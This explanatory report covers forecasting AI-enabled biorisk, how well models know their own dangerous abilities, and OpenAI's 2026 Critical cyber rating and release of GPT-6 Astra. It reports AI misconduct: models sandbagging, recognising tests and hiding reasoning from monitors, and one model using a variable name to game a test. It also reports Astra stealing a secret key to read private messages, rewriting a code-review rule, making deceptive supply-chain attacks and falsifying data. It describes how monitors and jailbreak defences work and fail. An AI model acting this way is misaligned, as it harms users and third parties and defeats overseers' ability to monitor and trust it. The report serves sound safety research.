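The errors add up to 1.04, so the Brier score is 1.04 ÷ 5 = 0.208. That is better than the 0.25 from always guessing 0.5, and the forecaster was on the right side of 0.5 in four cases out of five. But the one big miss is on the virus, which could do far more harm than the others, and a good average can hide such a miss. If the virus prediction counts ten times as much as each of the others, the score is (10 × 0.81 + 0.23) ÷ 14 = 0.595, which is much worse than the 0.25 that always guessing 0.5 still gets.

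The weights have to be written down before the results come in, or people will be tempted to choose weights that make them look good. One bad miss doesn't prove that an expert misunderstood the danger, since an event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten. The weighted score is most useful for deciding which mistake to discuss first.

A good record on such questions may not carry over to bigger ones. The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer forecasting tournament on existential risks, and in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it still treats the link between short-term and medium-term accuracy as an open question. Some of the answers won't be known until 2030.

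### Whether developers understand their own models

Predicting results is related to an older proposal by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In his March 2023 post *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, he proposed that evaluators should test developers as well as models. Developers would have to show that they understood what sort of model they had trained and why it had turned out that way, and the standard would become stricter as models became more capable.

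Hubinger's main concern was alignment. A model that wanted to deceive its evaluators could simply behave well during the tests, so good behaviour would prove little. He thought ordinary tests were more trustworthy for capabilities, because further training on a task should draw out what a model can do even if it would rather hide it. He kept to this view in a follow-up post, *When can we trust model evaluations?*

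He considered using predictions to measure understanding but doubted that it would work. A developer could predict a model's behaviour by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either one. Skill at predicting behaviour in ordinary tasks also may not extend to the rare cases that matter, such as a model turning against its developer, which nobody can safely stage as a test.

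The objection is weaker for biological capabilities because a laboratory trial can check much of what an overseer predicts. It still applies to the last part of the chain, since nobody can run a trial of an epidemic. An overseer could also get good at predicting test scores just by extrapolating from the last three models' scores. Each prediction should therefore come with a reason, such as "novices will fail at assembling DNA because the model gives them the wrong pieces", so that a correct number with a wrong reason is easy to spot. Hubinger suggested something similar in the comments under his post, where he wondered whether it might be enough for developers to explain each failure after it happens, if AI progress is slow.

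### Restating the threat model

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that judging whether AI increases biological risk takes both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. An overseer can check the threat model by writing it out from memory and asking an outside expert to correct it.

An expert who knew the Active Site trial would correct a board member who wrote, "Someone with no training could use our model to make a virus at home." The participants worked in an equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or set anything up. They did the tasks separately, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some of them. The virus they made was harmless, and nobody had to produce it in quantity or spread it. A better version would be, "Someone with basic training and access to a laboratory could use our model to get past failed experiments, but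 would still have to obtain restricted materials, make enough of the pathogen and release it."

The corrected version gives the board more guidance on what to do. It identifies DNA screening as a defence and people with some training as the group to study next. The most important corrections change the account of who acts, which step the AI makes easier, or which obstacles remain.

One expert may not be enough. A virologist can say whether the biology is right, but someone who has taught beginners might be a better judge of what beginners can do, given the virologists' forecasts for the trial.

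### Comparing independent rankings

Overseers can also rank the same capabilities separately and compare their lists before discussing them. If one person ranks five capabilities A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, D, E, they agree on the order of nine of the ten pairs. But they disagree about which danger to guard against first, and they may have the budget to address only one. A measure of agreement should therefore give more weight to the top of the list.

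When Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again three months later, the estimates of biological risk were much closer together. By then the forecasters had seen both the trial's results and one another's predictions, so there is no way to tell whether they were responding to the evidence or moving towards the group. Overseers who write down their rankings before they talk will at least know how much they disagreed at the start. A large disagreement usually means that they have different attackers or harms in mind, which the restated threat models should reveal.

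### Naming the result that would change the decision

The last check is to write down, before a test, which result would change a decision. The two FRI surveys show why. In the first, the median expert put the risk for 2028 at 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. The 77 forecasters in the second survey answered after FRI had announced that o3 had done so, but their median estimate was only 0.3%. A result that should have raised the estimate fivefold seems not to have changed it. The second survey asked a different group, and its question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. The second group may not have heard the news, or may have decided that the test mattered less than the first group thought.

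The trial's null result modestly lowered the median estimate of the risk, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. Most of the forecasters don't expect such results soon. Their median prediction is that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. But the forecasters in the first survey greatly underestimated AI's test scores, and this second group may be making a similar mistake about laboratory work.

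An overseer could turn these answers into a rule. For example, if a trial finds that AI raises novices' success by at least 15 percentage points, the company restricts the model's help with laboratory work until it has stronger safeguards. If the whole interval for the effect is below 1.5 times, the company may relax some restrictions for novices. Under this hypothetical rule, the 2025 trial would change nothing. The AI group did no better on the core tasks, so the company would not have to add restrictions, and the interval for a typical task reaches 2.62 times, so it could not relax them either. Without such a rule, executives might disagree about whether the null result proves the model is safe or should be dismissed because the trial was too small.

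The rule also needs an earlier trigger. Righetti points out that safeguards take months to build, so a company that starts only when a trial finds serious uplift will have none ready. He wants developers to decide separately when to start building safeguards and when those safeguards must work reliably. A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test is a reasonable trigger for starting the work, even if only a laboratory trial can show how much a novice gains.

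## What a model can say about its own dangerous abilities

An overseer could ask a system to list its most dangerous abilities in order and explain each one. This would take minutes, whereas Active Site's laboratory trial took more than a year. The answer might also include an ability that no evaluator had thought to test.

For the list to be useful, the model has to know what it can do, know enough about attackers and defences to judge which ability would cause the most harm, and be willing to report this honestly. Most experiments so far test whether models know their own abilities.

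### Predicting which questions it can answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gave an early and fairly hopeful answer. The Anthropic team drew 30 answers to each trivia question from a model, then trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher prediction than one it can't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

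The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, scored 0.864 for its predictions on new trivia questions. On kinds of task it had not practised predicting, its predictions scored 0.687 for writing Python functions and 0.606 for completing stories. When the team trained it on those tasks too, the scores rose to 0.881 and 0.853. The lower scores without that practice are a problem for the overseer's request, because the abilities that worry overseers most are often ones nobody has tested yet.

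The model might also have learned only which questions are hard for everyone. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different data. Model A's average prediction was 46% on questions that only A could answer and 41% on questions that only model B could answer. The gap for B was about seven points. So the predictions contained only a little information about the particular model.

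The model's predictions also changed with the material it was given. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, its estimate that it knew the answer rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers supplied a Wikipedia article containing the answer. Dangerous abilities also depend on the tools available, so an overseer who asks "Can you break into a hospital network?" should specify the tools, the time and the number of attempts.

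### Overconfidence on practical tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to predict their success at programming, which is closer to carrying out a cyberattack than answering trivia is. In their first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the other two families did not show this trend.

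The second experiment tested whether models learn from experience. Each model received nine job offers in a row and could accept or decline each one, earning $1 for correct code and losing $1 for a failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could do half of them on average. Even after repeated failures, every model predicted a success rate above 50%. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they declined more jobs. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions and roughly broke even.

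In the third experiment, ten models worked on longer software repairs and updated their estimates after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

Newer models have the same fault to different degrees. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks involved operating a computer through typed commands, and each model predicted its chance of success from the task description alone.

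| Model | Success on the easier test set | Overestimate | Success on the harder test set | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the three models, predicted that it would succeed about 80% of the time on the easier set, slightly above Tmax-9B's prediction for itself. The models' errors vary from task to task, so a model may also rank its own abilities wrongly. Its ranking could still be right if it overestimated all of them equally. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

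The number of attempts also matters. Qwen3.5-9B solved 42% of the easier tasks on the first try and 85% at least once in 32 tries. An attacker who can keep trying, and can tell when an attempt has worked, may care more about the second figure. A model that correctly reported a 42% success rate would understate the danger from such an attacker.

A model's estimate of its own success can change with the wording of the question. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which tested 12 models, a Llama model overestimated its success by about 25 percentage points when asked about confidence and by 15 points when asked about ability, but underestimated it by 12 points when asked about effort. On the confidence question, a Claude model underestimated its success by only about 3 points, while a small Qwen model overestimated its own by 41 points.

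In some model families, larger models seem less overconfident, but a small average error doesn't prove that a model knows its own abilities. A model that solves 95% of its tasks and predicts a 95% chance of success on every task has no average error, yet an overseer can't use those predictions to identify the 5% it will fail.

### A description of AI systems in general

When a model describes itself, it may be describing what AI systems usually do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with 12 models, counting three frontier models twice, with and without extended reasoning. The nine evaluations covered capability, bias, lying under pressure and other behaviour. Each model predicted how its results would vary across situations, and the researchers measured the correlation between its predictions and its actual results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect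 one.

When the model saw only a description of the situation, its answers about itself had a correlation of 0.04 with its behaviour. Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. Its answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour about as well (0.28), and other models' answers about themselves did at least as well (0.35). Frontier models' reports about themselves were not detectably better than smaller models', though the study couldn't rule out a small improvement.

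Models' predictions of their own capability across subjects had a correlation of 0.43 with their actual results, while the average of other models' measured results had a correlation of 0.83. The same subjects are hard for most models, so an overseer can learn a good deal about a new model from the test results of older ones. A self-report would be most valuable for an ability that only the new model has, but the evidence that models can identify such abilities is weak.

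The models' reports were also biased in their own favour. Models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general, but rated their own capabilities higher. Skill at hacking is both harmful and impressive, so it isn't clear from these results whether a model would overstate or understate it. Asking about "a capable AI agent" instead of "you" is a simple way to reduce the underreporting of harmful behaviour.

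Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text. This would also explain the better results in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found that large enough models recalled about the right amount when asked to list everything they had learned about particular topics. The training data contained those facts, but it usually doesn't describe a new model's abilities, because nobody could have measured them before the model existed.

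*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) offers evidence more favourable to self-knowledge. It reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, meaning that they can predict it better than other models can. In one of its tasks, a model must name the first, second or third word of an answer it is about to give, which is much narrower than estimating how often it could break into well-protected networks. Blandfort and Pawar argue that a model may compute something about its next answer while processing a question, but has no single place where it stores its success rate across many situations.

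Models also cannot reliably report what is happening inside them. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance, although the information needed for a correct answer was present inside them. One model always gave the same answer, but its confidence in that answer weakly indicated whether a change had been made (an AUROC of 0.647). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the evidence mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own internal states.

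### Knowledge of the world's defences

Even a perfectly accurate account of its own abilities wouldn't be enough for a model to rank them. A model might correctly report that it can exploit a certain software flaw but lack the information that most companies fixed the flaw last month. It might also have information on how to make a toxin but not on how carefully suppliers check their customers.

There is little direct evidence on how well models judge who would use a dangerous ability and what would stop them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave low estimates of the number of attackers when it stood in for security experts, which is a reason for caution. An overseer could ask the model only what it can do, and ask outside experts the questions about users and obstacles.

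### Whether the model will say what it knows

Models can sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than they are able to, and a model that did this could also leave an ability off its list. Barkan and colleagues think that overconfidence makes sandbagging easier to catch. A model aiming for a particular low score has to know which questions it could have answered. If it overestimates its ability, it will deliberately get too many questions wrong and score suspiciously far below its target. Models that were better at predicting their own success would give more useful lists, but their sandbagging would be harder to catch.

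A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models recognise tests. The models had to sort 746 records of AI conversations and computer work into those from tests (413) and those from real use (333). Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

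These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about this unprompted or acts on it. They also assume the models answered honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test, so a model that hid its awareness would look unaware.

*SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots. The models' written reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of the dangerous tasks that needed a single response and 6% of those in which the model kept adjusting its actions. These rates cover only the tasks where the researchers could read the reasoning, and most cases of suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That model acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that suspicion caused the safer behaviour. In one case the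 model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" response to the test, but decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

Other experiments come closer to showing a cause. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier researchers changed how often models took covert actions by inserting thoughts about being tested into their reasoning or removing them. The paper also describes a model trained to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning. After this training, it could still recognize a test from the prompt almost as well as before. The absence of such thoughts from a model's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized a test.

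### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Overseers would like to check a model's list of its dangerous abilities against its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If an ability appeared in the reasoning but not in the list, they would know something was wrong.

This check has become less reliable for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without detection and sometimes escaped notice during sabotage tasks.

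OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, which suggests that Astra may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but they depend partly on tests that Astra might recognise. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI concludes that overseers need ways of checking alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

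### Training models to report their faults

Developers could try to train models to report their abilities more accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes one design, in which a small model states its chance of finishing a task each time it acts, and training rewards it for estimates that match the outcome. This is practical because a computer can check whether the task succeeded. It would be much harder to reward a model for reporting a dangerous ability that nobody else knows about, since the developer would have no correct answer to compare with the report.

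Training a model to describe itself can also change what it is describing. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour they had trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. A developer who used this method would have to measure the model again after training, and would then already have the information it wanted from the model.

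A third line of work trains models to describe their internal activity in words. Models can explain their own internals better than other models can, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this apparent introspection follows from how the models are built, because a model already works with its own internal representations and another model would first have to learn to read them. Such explanations might still help evaluators who check them against direct measurements.

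### Testing the model's predictions

An overseer can use a model's list without trusting it, by treating the list as a set of predictions to test. The steps would be roughly these:

1. Evaluators write safe tests for each kind of dangerous ability, keep them out of the training data, and fix the tools, time and number of attempts.
2. The model ranks its abilities and gives a probability of success on each test before attempting any of them.
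3. Evaluators make a rival set of predictions without asking the model, for example from the results of similar models.
4. A separate team runs the tests and tries as hard as it can to draw out the model's full ability.
5. The model's ranking gains weight only in areas where its predictions beat the rival set.

Blandfort and Pawar's findings are the reason for the third step. Without it, overseers could trust a model's reports about its own abilities even if those reports only reflected which tasks are hard for most AI models.

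Evaluators could score both sets with the Brier score, as overseers can with their own forecasts, and set the weight at 1 minus the model's score divided by the rival score, or at zero if that is negative. In this invented example, lower Brier scores are better:

| Area | Model's Brier score | Rival Brier score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into networks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Solving problems in laboratory work | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 |
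| Persuasion | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.1 |

Suppose the model then gives itself a 70% chance of completing a kind of network attack that nobody has tested, while the evaluators put it at 40%. If the model's estimate has a weight of 0.4, the combined estimate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40%, or 52%. If the model gives itself a 5% chance at a new laboratory problem and the evaluators say 30%, the estimate stays at 30%. If there were only twenty tests, the small advantage in persuasion could easily be luck.

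A serious weakness of the procedure is that a model could get an excellent Brier score by predicting a 10% success rate and then failing on purpose. Evaluators could try to prevent this by testing a copy that hasn't seen the predictions, but two copies of the same model may well behave alike.

A safer rule would be to let the model's report move an ability up the list but never down. Evaluators would test for any dangerous ability the model reports and ignore its denials when ranking. Overconfident models would cause some unnecessary tests, but that is a less serious mistake than missing a real danger.

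### When overseers suspect sandbagging

If evaluators can't overcome suspected sandbagging, OpenAI's rules require them to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 intrusion tasks, refuses 15 and abandons another 10 for no clear reason. Its measured success rate is 30%, but a cautious evaluator would count the 25 doubtful cases as successes and use 55% instead. If the capability threshold were 50%, the company would have to treat the model as having crossed it.

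Even 55% might be too low, because some of the other 45 failures could also be deliberate. The evaluator could look at how similar models did on those tasks and use the higher figure. This will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but it also gives the developer a reason to improve its tests, since only better evidence can lower the estimate.

### What the list leaves out and what it gives away

Evaluators can test only abilities that somebody has thought of. If a model predicts its results well on a hundred known kinds of attack, that is little evidence about an ability that is on neither its list nor theirs. Kadavath and colleagues' model was much worse at judging unfamiliar kinds of task, and an unknown danger is likely to be unfamiliar. The most valuable item on a model's list may therefore be one the evaluators hadn't considered, even if the model has poor evidence for it.

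A detailed list could also help an attacker. An entry such as "I can find flaws in industrial control software" already suggests what to try, and an explanation of how the model would do it could be a partial plan. The board needs the category, the likely harm and the strength of the evidence. Only the few people who run the tests need the details, and they should ask for them in a secured setting. A developer should also make sure the public version of the model doesn't give the list to anyone who asks.

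The explanations can mislead honest overseers as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints to the answer in a question. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written explanations. People do something similar. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described participants who confidently gave reasons for their choices that were not the real causes. A model's clear account of why it is dangerous at one thing and harmless at another may therefore have little to do with what it can do.

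Overseers can check whether an explanation has taught them anything. Each overseer predicts the model's results on new tests, reads the explanation, and predicts again before seeing the results. An explanation that makes the predictions more confident but no more accurate has persuaded the overseers without teaching them anything.

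## GPT-6 Astra: from a critical rating to a limited release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after first saying that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, and so the first that might have required the company to halt development under its own framework.

### The warning of 7 August

In the first days of August, OpenAI's internal tests showed large advances in Astra's coding and hacking. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced this conclusion but gave no test scores. At that point the reviewers were OpenAI's own evaluators and the experts it had consulted. Testing by government agencies and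 outside safety organisations was planned but had not begun.

OpenAI also told the White House about the delay voluntarily, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than "has reached", but acting on it was sensible because tests can't prove that an ability is absent.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new, stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and encryption of the model's parameters. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI said it would eventually release the model, and the delay may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically over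 cyber concerns.

### Pauses with two causes

OpenAI had already slowed some of its research because of the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. The company knew that its models were skilled at hacking, and had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but it had not expected agents in a test to attack another company's systems.

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Some of Astra's training stopped as part of this response, not because of the Critical warning.

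By 18 August, smaller training runs were going ahead, but the largest planned run was still on hold and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It had also extended its monitoring, which had previously left out some training and testing that used tools. Under the new arrangement, detectors check a model's internal activity for warning signs and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

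That could leave a model running for an hour after the first sign of trouble. A skilled hacking agent can do a lot in an hour, so safety depends heavily on whether the isolated environment can contain it. The monitoring also takes substantial computing power. OpenAI estimated that it used about a fifth as much as the model activity it checked.

On 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. Four days after the restart, OpenAI formally rated the existing version Critical.

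### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI made the designation public on 1 September, and this time it described its evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI didn't fully trust the score, because some of the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

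OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI began disclosing both to the software's maintainers.

The most direct evidence came from tests on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

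Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found a similar improvement but a lower limit to Astra's abilities. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

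This makes the Critical designation harder to justify, because OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and its published expert tests cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents in those tests, and a difference in effort might explain why Irregular saw less. The rating still looks more like a cautious judgement than a result that clearly met the threshold. Caution seems right here, because rating Astra too low could put a very capable hacking tool in public hands without enough protection, which would be worse than the delay caused by rating it too high.

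In the other two tracked categories, OpenAI rated Astra High for biological and chemical weapons and below High for AI self-improvement. The biological rating depended partly on how OpenAI counted refusals. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the warning score of 80%, but it declined to answer many questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. Astra exceeded the warning score on three of four such tests.

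GPT-6 Astra stayed below the provisional thresholds on all four tests meant to detect Critical ability in biology. OpenAI based those thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to change them. OpenAI also retired an older test of whether a model can predict which proteins will bind, after noticing that some earlier versions of the model had used a variable name in the test software to work out how many correct answers to look for.

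### Ability, propensity and safeguards

OpenAI's system card reports dozens of results, and a reader can easily mistake a test of what Astra can do for a test of what it tends to do. The main cyber and alignment results sort out like this:

| What the test measured | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Irregular's challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
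| Ability | Breaking software modelled on OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Propensity | Attacking a planted, off-limits system during a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Propensity | Looking for a way round a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Propensity | Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 73 of 54,218 | 34 of 54,218 |
| Safeguards | Refusing forbidden cyber requests that use jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
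| Safeguards | Completing requests for a working demonstration of an attack, with standard access | 5% | 2.4% |

Astra was more capable than Sol on every ability test in the table and better behaved on every propensity test. OpenAI's argument for release rests mainly on this combination. But the improvements in behaviour are harder to verify than those in ability, because a successful attack proves that a model can attack, while a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in real use.

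### How much the safeguards hold back

The 91.5% refusal rate is for the model without OpenAI's extra filters. The comparison with Sol somewhat favors Astra, because OpenAI chose prompts that attacker models had designed to defeat its earlier models. To make the test fairer, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in Astra's training.

Even so, about one request in 12 got through. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the outer filters should stop many of them, but the calculation shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone.

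Four private companies tested the model together with its filters, and OpenAI let them see which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches, which also had access to Astra's reasoning and the filters' internal policies, did find new ways to get help with developing attacks. The company says it has added protections against these.

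The limits on access make a bigger difference than the change from one model to the next. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Defenders need such demonstrations to tell which flaws are urgent, but they are also useful to criminals, so much of the protection depends on OpenAI vetting people well and keeping their accounts secure.

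Even Daybreak Blue had to wait at launch. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that a small group of testers got Astra for advanced cybersecurity work first, and that the standard release refuses such tasks. A later announcement dated 5 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page introduces GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for cybersecurity agents.

OpenAI also added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions while it works and can pause a task that seems to go beyond what the user asked for. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company warned these pauses could interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Because the monitor runs alongside the model, harm can happen before it pauses a task. It also can't automatically pause some requests that developers send through OpenAI's programming interface.

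### Conduct when the limits are unstated

OpenAI designed the test with the planted system after the Hugging Face break-in. The company took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added an easier way to get the answers, by attacking part of the surrounding test system. Sol attacked it in more than half of its attempts. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI later ran a slightly updated version, in which Sol's attack rate was 59.6% and Astra's was still zero.

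The zero result comes from a test with only two planted services, and Astra did cross some boundaries in the simulated coding work. In one case, it searched a running service for its secret access key and used the key to read private messages, although the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. In another, it rewrote a rule that allowed changes to go live only from reviewed code. Serious cases like these occurred in 0.063% of tasks, so a million similar tasks would produce about 630.

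The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found worse behaviour in a different setting. It gave Astra very difficult simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and outside system, so nothing Astra did could cause real harm.

When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Some of these actions were supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on. Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took malicious action against outside targets in only two of 500 runs.

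One added instruction cut the rate by a factor of about 30. This fits OpenAI's description of misbehaviour in coding work, where models tend to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Overseers can use this finding now by stating the limits of every task, though they can't list every action a capable agent might think of.

OpenAI's system card gives no figure for Sol on this test, so the result doesn't show whether Astra behaves better or worse than its predecessor. Astra may have known it was in a simulation. It often considered this possibility in its reasoning and sometimes pointed out real mistakes in the simulated world. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the results would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But AISI notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated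 before going beyond their instructions.

The same doubt applies to the favourable results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in Apollo's tests Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo had three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than Sol's, so these figures may understate how often it recognises tests.

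### Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the release, and the company's leadership approved it. Both relied on an internal report about the safeguards. OpenAI published only a summary of that report because the full version could help attackers. Irregular, AISI, Apollo and the other outside testers supplied evidence but did not take part in the decision.

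OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified which safeguards would be enough. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when the rule began to apply.

If the rule applied from the designation on 1 September, OpenAI followed it. By then the company had identified two routes to severe harm, criminals misusing Astra and Astra acting without permission, and had built protections against both. It had also judged that those protections reduced the risk enough, so it had no reason to halt.

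If the rule applied from 7 August, OpenAI's record is weaker, because it slowed development but did not stop it. Eleven days later, the company had only started to implement its new security requirements, though some of Astra's training and evaluation was already running under them. Axios described the framework as requiring the company to "slow down", which is easier than halting.

The wording of the rule favours the later date, because a model that might be Critical hasn't yet reached Critical. But this gives a developer an incentive to put off deciding whether a model is Critical, since work can continue in the meantime. OpenAI doesn't seem to have exploited this, since it restricted Astra the day after its evaluators said the model might be Critical. A better rule would halt work when a company can no longer rule out a Critical rating, and let work resume once the company has either ruled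 it out or specified the safeguards.

OpenAI defends the decision by arguing that it served the rule's purpose, since the company held back parts of Astra's development and release at considerable cost and resumed work only under stronger controls. It also says, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. And it's hard to see how a company could have written detailed safeguards for Astra before knowing what Astra could do.

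Critics can reply that OpenAI decided what counted as enough while a valuable product was waiting for release. OpenAI had said that it would build on its safety framework and extend it, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) claimed in mid-August that the company had admitted its rulebook was outdated and was rewriting all of it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These allegations cover far more than Astra.

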